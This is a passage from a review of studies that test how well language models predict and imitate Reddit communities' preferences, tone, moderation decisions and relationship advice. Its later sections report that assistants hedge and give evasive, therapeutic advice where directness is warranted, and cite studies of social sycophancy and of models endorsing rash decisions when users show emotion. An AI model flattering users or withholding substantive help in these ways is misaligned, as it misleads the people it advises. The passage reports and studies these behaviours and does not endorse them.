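The choice between these explanations matters because R1 accounts for much of the apparent split. Across all 17 models, the correlation between accuracy on preferred options and writing rating is 0.36. Without R1 it is 0.71, so among the other 16, those better at recognising preferences are usually also better at writing. Clear exceptions include Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-32B, which are almost equally accurate on preferred options, although their ratings imply that GLM would win 90% of their writing comparisons.

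Some of that gap may come from differences in general writing ability. The test never has models reply without seeing the profile, so it cannot show how much of a high rating comes from adapting to the community. Ghaffari and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask whether models adapted to communities differ from a single model trained for everyone.

The writing task does not compare the replies with real comments either. Studies that do so find that models imitate people only partly. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, gave models Reddit users' past comments and had the models predict or fill in other comments. The models matched structure and formality better than expected, but understated joy and overstated anger. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), whole AI-written Reddit discussions could pass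 as human, but many participants found them too polite and formal, with no slang or swearing, and noticed that the AI users agreed with each other too much.

### Three judges and a profile

GPT-4o, Grok-4-Fast and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged the writing task by majority vote. To check their verdicts, Lin and Wei had three people label pairs of replies. The majority vote matched the human label in 97% of cases where the people chose a winner and 90% of cases where they saw a tie. Individual models matched only 84 to 91% of the wins and 68 to 76% of the ties.

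This is about as much improvement as three judges could bring if their mistakes were completely unrelated, which is surprising. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions that 100 people each had answered, mostly about whether one sentence follows from another. When k judges make errors with an average correlation of c, their votes carry as much information as

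k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. At that correlation, three judges would be worth 1.7. Perhaps errors about tone are less correlated than errors about logic. It is also possible that the 97% comes from a small sample, since Lin and Wei do not report how many pairs the people labelled.

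The people and the judges also had different instructions. The judges were instructed to evaluate "solely on style/tone alignment with the profile", while the people also considered whether a reply took the community's stance and addressed the question. If they still agreed almost always, stance must rarely have decided a comparison. A reply that sounds like r/Conservative but argues for the opposite politics would be a good test, though such replies may have been rare.

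More importantly, the annotators and the model judges both compared the replies with the profile, not with the community itself. The annotators were English speakers familiar with internet culture, and their instructions were to judge only by the profile. High agreement therefore shows that the judges read GPT-4o's profile much as people do. If the profile exaggerates a community's traits, the reply that best matches the exaggeration is rated best.

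GPT-4o wrote the profiles, competed and judged. Grok-4-Fast judged Grok-4, a closely related model. Judges may favour their own model family. They may also overlook faults they share with a contestant, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer are more likely to make the same mistakes. Neither bias can explain R1's lead, because none of the judges came from DeepSeek. Writing the profiles and judging did not put GPT-4o on top either, as it finished slightly below Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model from another company.

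### Identifying a community without the votes

The models did best at identifying communities, where GPT-4o reached 84% accuracy. In principle, the task requires a model to reason from preferences, for example that a group which favours the harshest answer is probably not a support forum. But the question and comments alone may reveal the community, and the thread may have been in the model's training data. Lin and Wei tested for this by removing the preference shares and dividing the resulting accuracy by the original accuracy.

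GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy, falling from 84% to about 78%. DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%, and most models kept at least 85%. GLM-4-32B, which kept 70%, relied more on the preference data. For the strongest models, then, this task mostly measures how well they match a text to a description, and their high scores are not evidence that they understand what communities prefer.

Lin and Wei call this leakage, but the test does not show that the models had memorised anything. The topic alone may be enough, as with the questions from which the ComPO researchers' classifier could identify the forum. The threads cover nearly five years, so one could separate the two causes by comparing threads from before and after a model's training data ended. Topic clues would help with both groups, but memorisation would help only with the older threads.

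### Why small communities score lower

Lin and Wei plotted accuracy against the number of subscribers and found that the models did well on popular subreddits and much worse on those with few subscribers. They do not state the size of the drop beyond the plot. They attribute it to the amount of data available from each community.

That is plausible, because a model has read far more text from r/AskReddit than from a forum with 2,000 subscribers. The gap in text is probably larger than the gap in subscribers. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) found that comments on Reddit increase faster than the number of users, so a subreddit with a tenth of the users has less than a tenth of the comments. Past cases from a community also seem to help models judge new ones. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), giving models the five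 most similar past cases from the same subreddit helped substantially in the six subreddits with the most cases in *PluRule*, and less in a test set that covered many more communities.

Noisier votes would produce the same drop even if a model understood every community equally well. Suppose 60% of members prefer comment A to comment B. If five members vote in a small forum, A wins 68% of the time, and if 101 vote in a large one, it wins 98% of the time. A model that always picked A would appear 30 points less accurate in the small forum. Votes in large forums can also be noisy. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), which describes an experiment with planted votes on Reddit, notes that a single downvote may be enough to hide a comment in a large thread.

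The profiles of small communities may also be worse. In a subreddit with little activity, the 50 most upvoted posts can include some that only a few people liked, and GPT-4o has less material to draw on. Lin and Wei found that accuracy rose when they replaced basic information about the subreddit with a written profile, and rose again when they supplied raw conversations. They did not report whether better descriptions helped small communities more than large ones.

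A subreddit's size may also be a proxy for how unusual it is. *The Language of Approval* (2025) compared models trained on single subreddits with one trained on all of them. The specialised models did better in subreddits whose subject matter was far from the Reddit average, while the general model did better in more typical ones. If small subreddits tend to be unusual, a general chatbot would do worse there even with plenty of text to learn from.

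Lin and Wei's data would allow a partial check by comparing small and large subreddits on items whose comments received similar numbers of votes. If their scores are about the same, noisy votes explain most of the gap. If the small subreddits still score lower, the models or the profiles represent them less well.

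## VASTU and CARE, tests of what communities value and how they react

In *CommunityBench*, a model chooses among several comments from one thread, but software that sorts a feed or helps moderators often has to judge a comment on its own. Researchers at the University of Illinois built *VASTU* to test whether models can do this. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and had models decide, one comment at a time, whether the community had rated it highly.

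The subreddits cover five topics with three forums each: gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017. The researchers labelled a comment HIGH if its score was in the top 5% for its subreddit and LOW if it was below the 70th percentile, and left out everything in between. They then drew up to 2,500 of each kind from every subreddit. (An appendix describes LOW as the bottom 30%, which would be a much narrower group.)

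The gap between the two groups makes the task easier than sorting a real thread. All four models the researchers retested did better when they narrowed HIGH to the top 1% and worse when they widened it to the top 10%. The labels are still noisy. A comment that nobody votes on keeps its starting score of 1, so readers probably overlooked many of the LOW comments rather than disliked them. The researchers acknowledge that timing and position in the thread affect scores, but they set no time condition like the one in the Stanford dataset.

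### How AUROC works

The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Suppose a model scores each comment by how likely it is to be HIGH, and every comment scoring above a cut-off is labelled HIGH. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the HIGH comments but also mislabels more LOW ones. The curve plots the share of HIGH comments caught against the share of LOW comments mislabelled, for every possible cut-off.

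The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly drawn HIGH comment gets a higher number than a randomly drawn LOW one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Because AUROC covers all cut-offs, a model can have a high AUROC and still miss most HIGH comments if its cut-off is too strict.

### Trained and prompted models

The best results came from ModernBERT, an encoder, a kind of language model that classifies text instead of writing it. The researchers trained a separate copy on each subreddit. They also fine-tuned two small language models with four billion parameters each, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and prompted three OpenAI models without training them. The table gives AUROC for models that were given only the comment.

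| Topic | ModernBERT | Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Questions and answers | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Advice | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Gaming | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Adding the subreddit's name and description raised GPT-4o's score from 0.58 to 0.61 and Gemma's from 0.65 to 0.66. When the models were also given the comment being replied to, GPT-4o reached 0.62, the best prompted result, and Gemma reached 0.71. Qwen3 rose from 0.64 to 0.70. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its score to 0.56.

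The researchers conclude that recognising local preferences requires training on data from the community, but their results only partly support this. A single ModernBERT trained on all 15 subreddits scored 0.73, one point below the average of the 15 separate copies, so most of ModernBERT's lead over GPT-4o does not depend on having a separate model for each forum. The lead may come from learning what high-scoring Reddit comments look like in general. The pooled model may also have inferred the subreddit from the text, as ComPO's researchers suspected their models did. The separate copies were at a disadvantage, however, because each had only a fifteenth of the data.

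Communities differ in what they reward. For a simpler model, the researchers calculated how much each feature of a comment pushed the prediction towards HIGH. Polite and supportive language was the strongest sign of a valued comment in advice forums, but it counted slightly against comments in gaming, science and politics. Talking about oneself also counted in a comment's favor in advice forums but against it in science forums. Low toxicity was a poor measure of what people value, since ranking comments by it gave an AUROC of 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

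### Six kinds of mistake

To find out why GPT-4o made mistakes, the researchers read 150 of them, ten from each subreddit, along with the model's written reasoning. They sorted the mistakes into six types. The first and fourth examples in the table come from the paper, and the others illustrate its descriptions.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong community norm | Rejecting an inside joke in a gaming forum as irrelevant |
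| "More effort is better" | Rejecting a witty one-line reply as low effort |
| Missing thread context | Calling "Only the second one" unclear without having seen the question |
| Wrong standard of evidence | Approving an answer in r/AskHistorians that sounds authoritative but is wrong |
| Humour and sarcasm | Reading "Great plan, what could go wrong" as sincere praise |
| Profanity | Rejecting a friendly comment because it contains a swear word |

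Penalties for short comments and for swearing were the most common. The researchers suspect that safety training has taught models to mistake sanitised text for what people want. Chatbots' default style tends to be thorough and polite, which is consistent with this explanation.

Some of the other mistakes may come from the test itself, since a person given the same prompt would also miss inside jokes. For this analysis, GPT-4o saw the comment without its thread. According to the appendix, the prompt also left out the information about the community.

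### The 5% in the prompt

*VASTU* reports that plain prompting missed over 80% of the comments that communities valued. The wording of the prompt could explain much of this. The researchers asked the models whether a comment would "likely receive high approval (top 5% of upvotes)" and accepted only HIGH or LOW as an answer. They did not tell the models that half of the test comments were HIGH. A rater who took the question literally and answered HIGH for only 5% of the comments would miss at least 90% of the HIGH ones.

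The published scores allow a rough check. Let h be the share of HIGH comments that a model labels HIGH, and m the share of LOW comments that it mislabels as HIGH. With equal numbers of both kinds and only yes-or-no answers,

AUROC = (1 + h − m) / 2

F1 = 2h / (1 + h + m).

GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.41, while GPT-5-mini had 0.53 and 0.20. If F1 refers to the valued (HIGH) comments, these scores imply that GPT-4o missed about 71% of them and mislabelled 13% of the LOW ones, while GPT-5-mini missed about 88% and mislabelled 6%. The "over 80%" figure therefore seems to fit only GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini labelled roughly 9% of all comments HIGH, close to the 5% in the prompt. Perhaps it did worse than the older GPT-4o partly because it followed the prompt more literally.

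One result counts against this explanation. When the researchers added three labelled examples from the same community to the prompt, which should have suggested that HIGH comments were not rare, GPT-4o's F1 rose only from 0.41 to 0.42. But the prompt still mentioned the top 5%, so a better test would be to tell the models that half the comments are HIGH and count how many HIGH comments they miss.

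### Yes-or-no answers and graded scores

The prompt also affects the AUROC figures. ModernBERT gave each comment a probability, so its curve has many points. The prompted models gave only HIGH or LOW, so each of their curves has a single point joined to the corners by straight lines, which usually makes the area under the curve smaller. If a model would assign HIGH a probability of 90% for one comment and 55% for another but labels both HIGH, its AUROC doesn't reflect that it ranked them correctly.

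How much this matters depends on the scores the models would have given. If GPT-4o's scores for HIGH and LOW comments followed two bell curves of equal width, its comment-only results would correspond to a graded AUROC of about 0.66 instead of 0.58. With the community information and the parent comment, the same calculation gives at least 0.74, about the same as ModernBERT. The real distributions may have other shapes, so these are not reliable estimates of GPT-4o's ability, but they show that the published gap between prompted and trained models could be much too large.

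The comparison with the fine-tuned models has a similar problem. The researchers trained these models to answer HIGH or LOW as well, but the published figures can't come from those answers alone. By the formulas above, an AUROC of 0.71 would require an F1 of at least 0.59, but Gemma's F1 was only 0.49. The AUROC was probably based on the probabilities Gemma gave to the two labels, which would have given it an advantage over the prompted models.

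Training on a community's past decisions probably does help a lot, even in a fair comparison. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on comments that moderators had removed or left up, and used graded scores for ChatGPT too. ChatGPT reached an AUROC of 0.72 when it was given the subreddit. BERT, a much smaller and older encoder model, reached 0.90 after training on each subreddit's moderation record.

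Newer models could also narrow the gap. GPT-4o and the test's third model, GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024, and GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025. Results on related tasks suggest progress has been modest. When Kachwala and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the full discussion, the original post and its images, its accuracy at finding broken rules rose only from 55.0% to 57.6%. A model with no skill would score 50%. CARE, a test of how well models imitate communities' reactions to news, includes an even newer model.

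### CARE and reactions to the news

In *HANDLE WITH CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) had models write the comments themselves. The researchers collected 2,194 Reddit posts from 2020 that linked to news articles about COVID-19, taking at most one post per month from each of 207 subreddits. For each post, they used up to five of the most upvoted direct replies as the community's real reaction, 9,947 in all.

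Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one comment per post under three conditions. In the first, the model was given only the headline and the first 500 characters of the article. The second condition added the subreddit's name. The third also added the subreddit's description of itself and required the model to analyse the community and the news in writing before commenting. Because the third condition added both the description and the written analysis, their effects can't be separated.

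GPT-5 then labelled the tone of every comment, real or simulated, with one adjective, such as "sarcastic" or "hopeful". Wen and colleagues sorted the 362 adjectives into 141 groups of synonyms and classed each as positive, negative, or neutral or mixed, a classification they call attitude. Three people checked the labels on 207 real comments and accepted 96.6% of them. They only judged whether GPT-5's word was acceptable, which is a weaker test than whether they would independently choose the same word. GPT-5 also had the name of the subreddit when it labelled a comment. If it associates a forum with sarcasm, it may label both real and simulated comments there as sarcastic, making them look more alike than they are.

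### Good averages and poor predictions

Wen and colleagues first compared whole communities. For each subreddit, they calculated the average attitude of its reactions and how much that attitude varied from post to post. They checked whether the subreddits that were most negative in reality were also the most negative in the simulation. Naming the subreddit improved this match, most of all for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The third condition improved it further for Gemini 2.5 Pro but made it slightly worse for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

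The results for single posts improved much less.

| Model | Information given | Attitude matches | Tone matches | Sarcastic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | News only | 63% | 41% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Subreddit name | 62% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Name, description, reasoning | 60% | 37% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | News only | 59% | 36% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Subreddit name | 63% | 42% | 28% |
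| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Name, description, reasoning | 62% | 38% | 23% |

Twenty-two percent of the real comments were sarcastic. A tone counts as a match if it belongs to the same synonym group as the tone of any real reply to that post.

Community information did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on single posts. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the subreddit's name raised its scores by 4 points on attitude and 6 on tone, more than the sampling error of about 2 points on each figure. But it started lower, so the name only brought it level with Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores without the name. When the real reaction was not negative, both models' comments were more negative on average than the community's. Naming the subreddit reduced this error but did not remove it.

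A model can match a community's average reaction while often mispredicting its reactions to individual posts. Suppose a subreddit reacts negatively to 70% of news posts and positively to the rest. A model that predicts a negative reaction to a random 70% of posts reproduces the average exactly, but its predictions match the real reactions only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always predicts a negative reaction is right 70% of the time but gets the average wrong. To do well on both measures, a model has to predict which stories the community will dislike.

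Wen and colleagues describe the drop from averages to single posts as a collapse, which is too strong for the attitude scores. They also calculated that predicting each post's attitude from its most upvoted real reply would give a match only 68% of the time. Replies to the same post often disagree, so even a real member's comment would frequently miss. Random tones matched 40% of the time, and both models scored much closer to 68% than to 40%.

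The tone scores are harder to interpret because a comment in a common tone can easily match by chance. Each post has four or five real replies, and a sarcastic comment matches if any one of them is sarcastic. If sarcastic replies were spread at random, a model that was always sarcastic would match about 70% of posts, far more than either Gemini model did. Sarcastic replies probably cluster under certain posts, which would lower that figure, but writing too much sarcasm would still raise a model's score. This could explain why tone matches fell when the third condition reduced sarcasm to the real level, even if the models understood the posts as well as before.

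Naming the subreddit also did not help every community. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, tone matches improved in 95 subreddits and got worse in 75. For 2.5 Pro, they improved in 79 and got worse in 85. Wen and colleagues interpret this as unequal benefit, but each subreddit has only about 11 posts, so one extra match changes its score by 9 points, and splits like these could easily arise by chance. The drop from the name-only condition to the third condition is clearer. For 3.1 Pro, scores fell in 86 subreddits and rose in 53, and for 2.5 Pro, they fell in 93 and rose in 59.

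### How both studies can be right

*VASTU*'s results resemble CARE's results for single posts. In both, giving the model the subreddit's name improved results by a few points at most, and written reasoning did not reliably help. CARE also found that telling a model about the community made simulated communities look more like the real ones. Such information made little difference in *VASTU*, but this does not contradict CARE's finding because *VASTU* has no measure of community averages.

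The two tasks also draw on different knowledge. A model that knows a forum is sarcastic can get closer to the forum's average by writing more sarcastic comments, but this knowledge is little help in telling popular comments from ignored ones, because many of the ignored comments are sarcastic too. Kumar and colleagues saw this when they added subreddit names to their reward models and gained at most 1.2 points. Comments often succeed because of their timing, wit or fit with the conversation, which a general description of the community does not capture.

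So a model could estimate reasonably well whether r/science would react more critically than r/UpliftingNews to a year of vaccine news, but predict poorly how either would react to a single new story. Researchers who replace a community with a simulation need to test it on the kind of question they plan to ask.

### What moderators remove

Moderation studies instead use removed comments as a record of what communities accept, and they also show that naming the community can help a model. Kim and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits. Its average F1 at identifying removed comments was 0.56 without the subreddit's name and 0.70 with it. When they added the subreddit's official rules, F1 was 0.68 and AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.63.

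Kim and colleagues give two reasons why the rules did not help. Most violations are things like insults and spam, which ChatGPT already recognises, and moderators' more specific criteria often do not appear in the written rules. In r/Games, for example, moderators often removed comments that criticised game companies, although no obvious rule covers this. In 16% of the subreddits, moderators had also removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that contained the word "mod". The dataset has equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, whereas moderators remove only about 5% of comments on Reddit. Adjusted for this, 90% in the dataset corresponds to about 32% in ordinary use, which is still far above average.

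Rules helped in some communities despite the drop from 0.70 to 0.68. They raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48 in r/fantasyfootball and from 0.57 to 0.70 in r/Games, so they must have lowered it elsewhere. The drop may also reflect a change in the question. Kim and colleagues asked whether moderators would delete the comment when they gave only the name, but whether the comment was prohibited when they gave the rules. Moderators delete some comments that no rule prohibits, so the second question is further from what the test measured.

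Models can also learn to use written rules better. *Asking For It* (2025) describes models trained on moderation records from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar network, to pick the rule from a community's full list that best applies to a comment. They also worked well on communities and rules that were not in their training data. Showing models similar past cases can help too, but not every model makes good use of them. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, seeing such cases often led Laya, one of the two models tested, to flag more or fewer comments without getting better at telling good comments from bad.

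According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), Reddit has introduced a tool called Rules Hub, in which an AI model checks what people post against the purpose behind each subreddit's rules. Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities, and moderators can choose whether it flags suspected violations or removes them automatically.

Moderators disagree with one another, so even a perfect reading of the rules would not settle every case. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 subreddits that publish their logs. About one in seven belonged to a case in which two moderators made opposite decisions. Nearly half of these disputed actions came from cases that involved a bot, and many of the disputes were simple corrections. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched"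 because its filter matched "tren". Most of the 24 subreddits deal with political or controversial subjects, so disputes may be rarer elsewhere.

Models did worse on comments that human moderators had disagreed about. Alipour and colleagues gave six models the community's description, its rules and the comment, and asked whether to approve or remove it. The best model, Llama 70B, had an average F1 of 0.61 on undisputed cases and 0.51 on disputed ones. Random guessing would score about 0.50. The test treated the last moderator's decision as the correct answer, so some answers would have been the opposite if a different moderator had been on duty. Moderators who overruled a colleague had served an average of 51 days longer than that colleague.

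## Assistant advice compared with r/relationship_advice

ComPO and *CommunityBench* gave models a community to imitate. Most people who take a personal problem to a chatbot don't name a forum, so they get the model's default advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared that default with popular replies in r/relationship_advice. In one example, a man who has saved for a house for eight years resents that his girlfriend earns less and wonders whether to leave her. The top reply called him selfish and told him to break up because she deserved someone better. A model's reply thanked him for sharing his feelings and suggested that he reflect on his priorities and communicate openly.

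### Posts, replies and word lists

Van Nuenen collected 32,630 posts from October 2025 to January 2026 and kept the 11,565 that had at least one top-level comment of 200 or more characters, with a score of 5 or more, from someone other than the poster. The highest-scoring of these comments on each post represented the community. The 200-character minimum excludes the shortest verdicts, so the forum may be blunter than the comparison suggests.

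Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4.1-nano, Ministral 8B and a DeepSeek model each answered every post. All are cheap to run, and most are small. The DeepSeek model appears in the paper as v3.2, but its identifier in the appendix belongs to an earlier version, V3-0324. The models received only the body of each post, without the title, the forum's name or any instructions.

To avoid relying on an LLM judge, van Nuenen counted words. Two of his measures are

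certainty ratio = boosters / (boosters + hedges)

leave ratio = leave words / (leave words + stay words).

Boosters are words like "definitely" and "clearly", and hedges are words like "might" and "perhaps". Leave words include "divorce", "dump" and "run", and stay words include "communicate", "compromise" and "forgive". The measure of therapeutic language counts terms such as "boundaries", "healing" and "self-worth" per 1,000 tokens.

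Such counts can be misleading for a single reply. "Leave while he's at work, stay with your sister and don't communicate with him" contains one leave word and two stay words, so its leave ratio is only 0.33. A long answer that discusses several options will also tend to mention staying, even if it recommends leaving.

| Measure | Top Reddit reply | DeepSeek | Gemini | Ministral | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
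| Certainty ratio | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Leave ratio, all posts | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Leave ratio, 153 high-consensus posts | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Therapeutic terms per 1,000 tokens | 2.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 11.0 |

The models' average leave ratio was 0.30, about half the forum's. Their replies also expressed less certainty than the Reddit replies, although both contained more hedges than boosters. When van Nuenen reran 500 posts with less randomness in the models' output, the scores barely changed, and the differences from the forum stayed above half a standard deviation.

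Therapeutic language was two to five times as dense in the models' advice as in the forum's, even for practical questions. When a poster asked how to split rent with a partner who earns more, forum users recommended dividing it in proportion to income. A model's advice was that the poster should honour their boundaries around financial security while staying open to the partner's perspective.

Two people checked these contrasts by reading 50 pairs of replies. They judged the human reply more certain in 72% of pairs and more in favour of leaving in 76%, and the model's reply more therapeutic in 96%. The therapeutic result is the most reliable, because both readers saw a clear difference in 44 pairs and always agreed on its direction. For certainty, both saw a clear difference in only 25 pairs and agreed on the direction in 24. For leaving, both saw one in only 20 pairs and agreed on all of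 them. The 72% and 76% therefore probably include pairs in which only one reader noticed a difference. The pairs also came from posts about controlling partners, infidelity and break-ups, where the forum's commenters are especially likely to favour leaving.

### Clear cases

If the models hold back only because a situation is unclear, they should become more direct when it is clear. Van Nuenen tested this on two sets of posts. The first was the 891 posts that all four models, when sorting posts into 70 types of problem, placed in a type involving harm. The leave ratio on these was 0.64 for the forum and 0.39 for the models. The second was 153 high-consensus posts, on which at least 70% of the qualifying comments used the language of leaving. The forum's ratio on these was 0.87, and the models' average was 0.46.

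He concludes that the models' advice is only so direct, however clear the case is. He calls this pattern "recognition without authorization" because the models' replies mention red flags and gaslighting about as often as people's replies do, but seldom recommend acting on them.

The figures better support a weaker claim, that the models leaned towards leaving about half as much as the forum did overall, and not much more or less than that in clear cases. The models did become more direct in clear cases, as their average leave ratio rose from 0.30 on all posts to 0.39 on the harm posts and 0.46 on the high-consensus ones. The gap between forum and models was slightly smaller on the harm posts than on all posts (0.25 instead of 0.28). It grew to 0.41 on the high-consensus posts, but both ratios were about one and a half times their usual level there. Some of that growth also comes from how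 the posts were selected, because choosing them by how much commenters talk about leaving raises the forum's ratio.

### Default and ability

A model might give cautious advice because it can't write any other kind or because caution is its default. To test this, van Nuenen prompted the models to respond to 500 posts as a commenter on r/relationship_advice would. This narrowed the gap between models and commenters by 48% for hedging and 38% for advice to leave. If these posts are typical, the models' leave ratio rose from about 0.30 to 0.41, still well below the commenters' 0.58.

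DeepSeek changed most visibly, telling one poster to "DUMP HER" because six years was too long to wait for a commitment. It can clearly give blunt advice, and it sometimes did so unprompted, as when it ended a reply about a domineering boyfriend with "RUN." GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging after the same instruction, so it may be unable to give advice this blunt.

A third measure moved the other way. Van Nuenen compared phrases that permit action, such as "you can leave" or "you don't owe", with phrases that validate feelings, such as "that sounds really hard". Reddit replies had five permitting phrases for each validating one, while the models had about one for every four. The persona prompt widened this gap by 77%. Van Nuenen infers that alignment suppresses permission to act most persistently.

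The word list may instead explain this result. The permitting phrases in the appendix don't include commands like "dump her", so the bluntest advice may add nothing to the score. Sympathetic phrases count in full, and the models used them more than 100 times as often as the forum, even without the prompt. A model that became both blunter and chattier could appear to grant less permission.

### What would establish the cause

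The persona test shows that at least some of the caution is a default, but not where the default comes from. Van Nuenen considers safety training the most plausible source, but says his design can't rule out the mix of text the models learned from or the general training that turns a model into an assistant. The missing context may also matter, since a human counsellor given the same post with no mention of Reddit probably wouldn't write like a Redditor either.

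OpenAI wants a default like this for ChatGPT. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should help the person think it through. But the post is about ChatGPT and came out after GPT-4.1-nano, so it can't explain that model's replies.

The most direct test of where the caution comes from would give the same posts to one model after pretraining on raw text, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference tuning. If the caution appeared only after preference tuning, that stage would be the likely source. Researchers could then train several copies of the model that differ only in whether the preferred answers are directive or cautious. Prompt format would need care in the early versions, because a model trained only on raw text continues whatever it is shown, and laying out the post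 as a Reddit thread would make a Reddit-style reply more likely.

Two experiments have compared training stages on related behaviour, with opposite results. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, measured how often reassurance takes the place of practical help. Their raters mentally deleted the supportive sentences from a reply and judged whether a useful answer was left. LLM judges applied the same test to replies from OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released every training stage, using questions that combined distress with a practical obstacle. Reassurance replaced practical help in 52.3% of replies both before and after supervised fine-tuning, and in 13.8% after preference tuning.

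Cheung, Maier and Lieder found the reverse for a bias towards doing nothing in moral dilemmas. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had a strong bias of this kind, and the version without fine-tuning did not. Neither experiment measured advice to leave a partner. Ariel and Laban could class a reply that recommends couples counselling as practical help, even if it is the kind of reply van Nuenen means when he says that models withhold permission.

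Model size may also be a cause. Ariel and Laban found that reassurance replaced help in 37.7% of Llama 3 8B's replies to their difficult questions, but in less than 1% of replies from six of the seven frontier models. The rate for the seventh, GPT-4o, was 17%, so capability is not the whole explanation. Van Nuenen's results may not carry over to larger and newer models, and he says someone should repeat the study with them.

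Models do sometimes approve rash plans. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement of Premature Decisions* (2026) tested this with imaginary users, including an office worker who wanted to quit and write full time on a side income of about $75 a month, and who asked to be told it would be fine. Adding emotional language without changing the facts made five of six commercial models more likely to approve. Models' apparent reluctance to authorise action may therefore partly reflect a habit of following the user's lead, since people who post about a relationship are often torn.

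### Whether a popular norm is a good target

Van Nuenen chose r/relationship_advice because its norms are extreme enough to make differences easy to measure. He warns that it is not a representative sample of human advice, and he does not recommend that models copy it. Friends, relatives or strangers offline would probably be slower to recommend a break-up.

Some of the gap would probably remain if assistants were compared with a milder group than r/relationship_advice. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' answers with human answers to 3,027 personal questions from several sources. The models used indirect language in 87% of answers, compared with 20% for people. In 53% of answers, the models suggested only ways to cope with the situation or think about it, without changing it, compared with 17% for people. The paper also found that preference-tuning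 datasets reward this sort of face-saving, which gives some support to van Nuenen's suspicion about training.

The best argument for matching a forum is that its members chose it. Reddit has many advice forums, and *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* describes how they split into friendly and rival offshoots, so someone who dislikes one forum's manner can look for another. Some people go to r/relationship_advice for its bluntness. Refinery29 (2021) interviewed a woman called Rachel who partly wanted Redditors to tell her to end her relationship, to confirm that she was allowed to. Eight people replied, and she broke up with her boyfriend by text.

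Forum regulars have also read thousands of similar stories and may spot a pattern that is hard to see in one person's account. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and had started timing her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling behaviour, told her she didn't need his permission to live her life and advised her to plan how to leave. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. If the husband is dangerous, that conversation could put her at risk. Models also urged posters to consider their partner's point of view more often than the forum did. GPT-4.1-nano did so 10 times as often, and Ministral 32 times as often.

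But the argument from choice supports matching the forum only when a model works inside it or when a user asks what the forum would say. Someone who pastes the same story into a chatbot has not chosen r/relationship_advice and may never have heard of it.

The forum's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its advice is right. Confident comments attract votes, and commenters hear one side of a story, can't check whether the poster has money or somewhere to go, and rarely learn what happened next. Agreement seems to depend partly on how familiar the story is. Controlling behaviour made up 28% of the high-consensus posts but 8% of all posts, while family conflicts and cultural differences were much rarer in high-consensus posts than overall. Rachel's case also shows how much a few strangers can influence a poster. She said she had been willing to stay and would have been more hopeful if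 people had told her it could work.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts some of what the forum rewards as sycophancy, such as agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. An automatic grader judged Claude sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations in which people sought personal guidance. A top-voted reply from r/relationship_advice could easily be judged sycophantic, and the forum's members could find a less sycophantic reply evasive.

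Even correct advice can cause harm if it ignores the risks of following it. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), many participants thought models gave helpful advice about abuse through phones and other devices, but hesitated to follow it because they feared retaliation. Experts raised the same concern.

The forum's norms are also changing. *The Relationship Advice Making us Lonelier* (Boardman) describes an analysis of fifteen years of r/relationship_advice, in which advice to communicate and compromise steadily declined while advice to leave, set boundaries or go to therapy became much more common. A model trained to match the forum in 2010 would give different advice from one trained on the forum today, and popularity alone can't show which advice is better.

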